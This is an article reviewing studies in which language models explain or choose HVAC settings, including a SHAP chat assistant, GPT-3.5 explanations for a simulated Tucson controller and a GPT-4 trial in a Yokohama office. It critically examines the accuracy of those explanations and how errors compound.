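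Even at 94% accuracy, the system has only a 73% chance of interpreting all five of a user's questions correctly, if the errors are independent. A misinterpretation may be hard to notice. "Which feature matters most?" could refer to case 38 or to the whole dataset, and either reading would produce a plausible ranking. The system shows which functions it is going to run, so a user who reads that line can catch the mistake.

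### The test with three specialists

Three energy specialists, each with 10 to 20 years of experience, tried two interfaces to the same forecasting model, the assistant and a conventional dashboard with SHAP charts and sliders. With each, they had to find the prediction for one case, the feature that contributed most, the new prediction if the indoor temperature changed to 20 °C, the size of the model's error, and another example of how the prediction could change.

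Participants gave 14 correct answers out of 15 with the dashboard (93%) and 15 out of 15 with the assistant (100%), a difference of one answer. Everyone used the dashboard first, and the second set of questions was identical except for the case number, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The researchers acknowledge both the fixed order and the small sample.

The three specialists also rated the interfaces from 1 to 5. Their scores for the dashboard ranged from 2 to 5 for ease of use and from 2 to 4 for willingness to use it again, while all three gave the assistant a 5 on both. Ratings of trust and understanding rose less uniformly, and two specialists gave the assistant only 3 or 4 on these.

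The researchers interpret the lower trust ratings as healthy caution. But the specialists never had to accept or reject an output during the test, so it could not measure appropriate reliance. Four of the five questions had a single number or feature name as the answer. The test therefore shows that the specialists could find information through a chat, which is useful, but not that they could judge a forecast better.

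### Turning attributions into prose

Nanduri and colleagues use a language model only at the end of their process. Their software collects the predictive model's type and prediction, the most important features, the direction of each effect, and scores for fidelity and stability. It inserts these into a fixed prompt to request about five bullet points for non-technical readers. The points should cover what the plot shows, the main findings, the important features, how the predictive model makes decisions, and any worrying patterns or biases.

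A list of attributions contains little evidence about bias, so the language model has to write about bias from general knowledge. The fidelity score may also encourage too much confidence, because SHAP passes it almost automatically. Nanduri and colleagues report no test of whether the generated text was accurate or whether anyone understood it better than a chart.

The choice of underlying model could change the whole explanation. In one study of building-energy data, a neural network relied mostly on building type, while a random forest relied mostly on floor area. The neural network's SHAP values were also much more sensitive to small changes in the inputs, with a stability of 0.719 compared with 0.982 for the random forest, but a language model could describe either set of values with equal confidence.

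### Explaining a controller in Tucson

Zhang and Chen combined Shapley values with GPT-3.5 to explain a predictive controller for one zone of a simulated office in Tucson, Arizona. Each hour, the controller compares all 25 combinations of whole-degree cooling setpoints from 22 to 26 °C for the next two hours. One neural network predicts the room temperature and another predicts the cooling power. The controller chooses the combination with the lowest total of cooling power and penalties for exceeding a power limit.

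The limit is normally 5,000 W, which the zone rarely reaches. During one-hour demand-response events, when the building is supposed to use less electricity, the limit drops to between 750 and 1,750 W. The controller can cool the room beforehand.

To explain a decision, the software collects the readings, the power limits, the chosen setpoints and the SHAP values for the networks' predictions. It prompts GPT-3.5 to describe the three largest SHAP values and suggest why those inputs matter. The researchers' template supplies wording for three scenarios: an event is coming and the controller cools the room early, an event is coming and the controller does not, or no event is coming. GPT-3.5 picks the scenario and fills in the details.

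In the sample explanation, it is 3 p.m. on 1 August and the limit will fall to 1,311 W in the second hour. The controller sets 25 °C for the first hour and 26 °C for the second. The predicted cooling power is 2,175 W and then 830 W, which is within the limit. An operator can see from this explanation that the room is getting cooler now because of a limit that applies later, a reason SHAP values alone would leave out.

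GPT-3.5 identified the correct scenario in all 744 hours of August. Of these, 654 had no event coming, 74 had an event without early cooling, and 16 had early cooling. The task was easy because the prompt spelled out the criteria, and a few lines of ordinary code could apply them just as reliably. Zhang and Chen checked the explanations and answers for only the first three days. They report that its reasons for each scenario were correct, but they do not separately score the paragraphs about SHAP.

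Those paragraphs contain errors. In one, GPT-3.5 described the base value of 1,545 W as the model's prediction from all the features. The prediction was about 2,065 W. In another, it wrote that outdoor temperature had a negative impact on cooling energy and, in the same sentence, that hotter weather requires more cooling. Software could catch both mistakes by comparing the text with the numbers.

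A third error is harder to catch automatically. In the 3 p.m. example, sunlight lowered the predicted cooling power by 302 W. GPT-3.5 wrote that this seemed counterintuitive, but that solar radiation often generates renewable energy, which could offset the energy needed for cooling. But the network predicts how much cooling the room needs, and solar panels would not reduce that. The negative value might come from correlated inputs or from a flaw in the network. An engineer should test the network with different amounts of sunlight, but the invented reason makes that test seem unnecessary.

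Zhang and Chen also asked what would happen if an operator ignored the event and kept the setpoint at 26 °C. GPT-3.5's answer was that the building might exceed the limit and incur penalties, but it included no figures. The controller had already calculated the predicted power and the penalty, because keeping 26 °C for both hours is one of the 25 combinations. A system that called the controller's functions could have reported both. The answer also listed higher energy consumption as a risk, which is doubtful because cooling a room early usually uses more energy overall than holding the setpoint constant.

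A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with signs and base values than GPT-3.5, but it might also invent a more convincing reason for a strange attribution.

### When the language model is the controller

In the Tucson example, the setpoints came from a search whose calculations an engineer can repeat. In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) instead let GPT-4 choose the temperatures in a real office in Yokohama, Japan. The 322-square-metre office has seven HVAC units and held about 19 people on an average day. The trial lasted about a month and a half between January and March.

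Every two hours, the software sent GPT-4 the room temperatures, the weather, the estimated power use, the earlier settings and the occupants' ratings of how hot or cold they felt. It ran GPT-4 ten times and selected the most common setting for each unit. People checked the settings for safety and entered them by hand.

Electricity use was 48% lower and the occupants' discomfort score 26% lower than with the office's usual constant setting of 23 °C. In the examples the researchers describe, GPT-4 chose settings of 19 or 20 °C and switched units off when people reported being comfortable. The trial did not include a simple rule that made the same choices, so we cannot tell how much of the saving required a language model.

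The researchers later tested whether asking for reasons made the settings more consistent. They gave six language models the records from 13 days of the trial and told them to justify each temperature using the sensor data and feedback. They then compared the temperature from one answer with reasons to the average from ten answers without them. The two were within 0.5 °C of each other more than 90% of the time for Gemini 2.0 and more than half the time for the other models.

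Sawada and colleagues conclude that giving reasons stabilises the predictions and could replace repeated runs. Their evidence is incomplete because they do not report how close a single answer without reasons would have come. They also judge each model against its own answers, so a model that always chose 20 °C for a bad reason would score perfectly.

Another experiment shows that a model's recommended settings reveal little about its reasons. The researchers gave GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 the data for the afternoon of 7 March, and all three recommended the same temperatures. They then asked each model for a formula that weighed comfort against energy use. GPT-4o gave more weight to saving energy, while o1 and Gemini 2.0 put comfort first. o1's formula also included a penalty for sudden changes in the setpoint.

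Three models can reach the same answer in different ways, so their formulas do not have to agree. But each model wrote its formula after choosing the temperatures, and the researchers did not check whether the formula would lead to those temperatures. An engineer could check this by calculating the settings each formula leads to and comparing them with the ones the model recommended.

Engineers can also test the reasons a language model gives in words. If the model justifies a higher setpoint by saying that someone near the window felt cold, an engineer can resend the same data with that person's rating changed to "comfortable". If the setpoint stays the same over several runs, the complaint probably didn't determine it. The test is safe and takes little effort because no equipment has to move.

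### How much evidence comes from real buildings

Trials like the one in Yokohama are rare. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies and found only four that reported pilots in real buildings. Two of the four describe the Yokohama office, so there were three separate deployments. None of the studies reported sustained use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation.

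The reviewers classed no study as ready for industry, three as close to ready and 63 as research only. One person did all the coding. The search covered a single database up to the end of March 2026 and excluded preprints and vendor demonstrations, so companies may have more experience with these systems than the review shows.

Accuracy figures in this literature are often weak evidence of how good the explanations are. Neubauer and colleagues describe a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers fine-tuned to diagnose HVAC faults. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but it could still give incorrect causal reasoning for a correct diagnosis. A technician who followed that reasoning might replace the wrong part. Neubauer and colleagues recommend that a person review any output that affects safety, and that the system log its prompts, sources, outputs and any overrides.

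### How an error gets into the answer

Suppose an operator asks why the cooling forecast for 3 p.m. is so high. The language model might call the function for global importance instead of the one for a single prediction. Even if it calls the right function, the SHAP values may be unstable. And even if the SHAP values are sound, the language model may add a cause that they don't support, as it did with the solar panels.

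Errors at separate steps add up. If the system chooses the right function 94% of the time, the top feature is stable in 90% of cases and the prose is correct in 95%, only about 80% of answers will be right at every step. The last two figures are hypothetical, but the calculation shows how a high score for parsing questions can overstate the accuracy of the answers.

Each step needs its own check. The interface can display the function and the case number next to the answer. The software can repeat the attribution with slightly different inputs and name a top feature only if it stays on top. It can also compare every number and direction in the text with the original output. The safest approach to causes is to label them as suggestions for the operator to investigate, or to leave them out and use fixed sentences. Participants in the survey by Fiori and colleagues preferred a language model's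 wording to fixed sentences, but fixed sentences prevent invented details, such as a solar panel that doesn't exist.

The operator can't use any of these checks to determine whether the forecast itself is right. LIME gave nearly the same ranking for a correct and an incorrect energy estimate, so a language model that received only those rankings would have had no basis for describing the two estimates differently.

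### Do follow-up questions help?

The main argument for a chat interface is that users can question the first answer. *Explainability Assistant* presents dialogue as a way for people without technical training to explore a model. A dashboard covers only the questions its designer expected. In a chat, an operator who doubts that sunlight reduces cooling could ask for the forecast with half as much sun, then with none.

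A follow-up question gives the user new evidence about the model when it triggers a new calculation, as when the assistant reruns the forecasting model to answer a what-if question. In the Tucson example, GPT-3.5 answered from the existing explanation and its general knowledge, so another question could have produced more text based on the same mistake.

Follow-up questions also depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. An operator who knows that the building has no solar panels will question an explanation about renewable energy, but a new employee might not. The paper on the assistant cites the concern that conversation can create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. A study could test for this by planting wrong attributions in some chats and recording how often engineers ask the question that would expose them.
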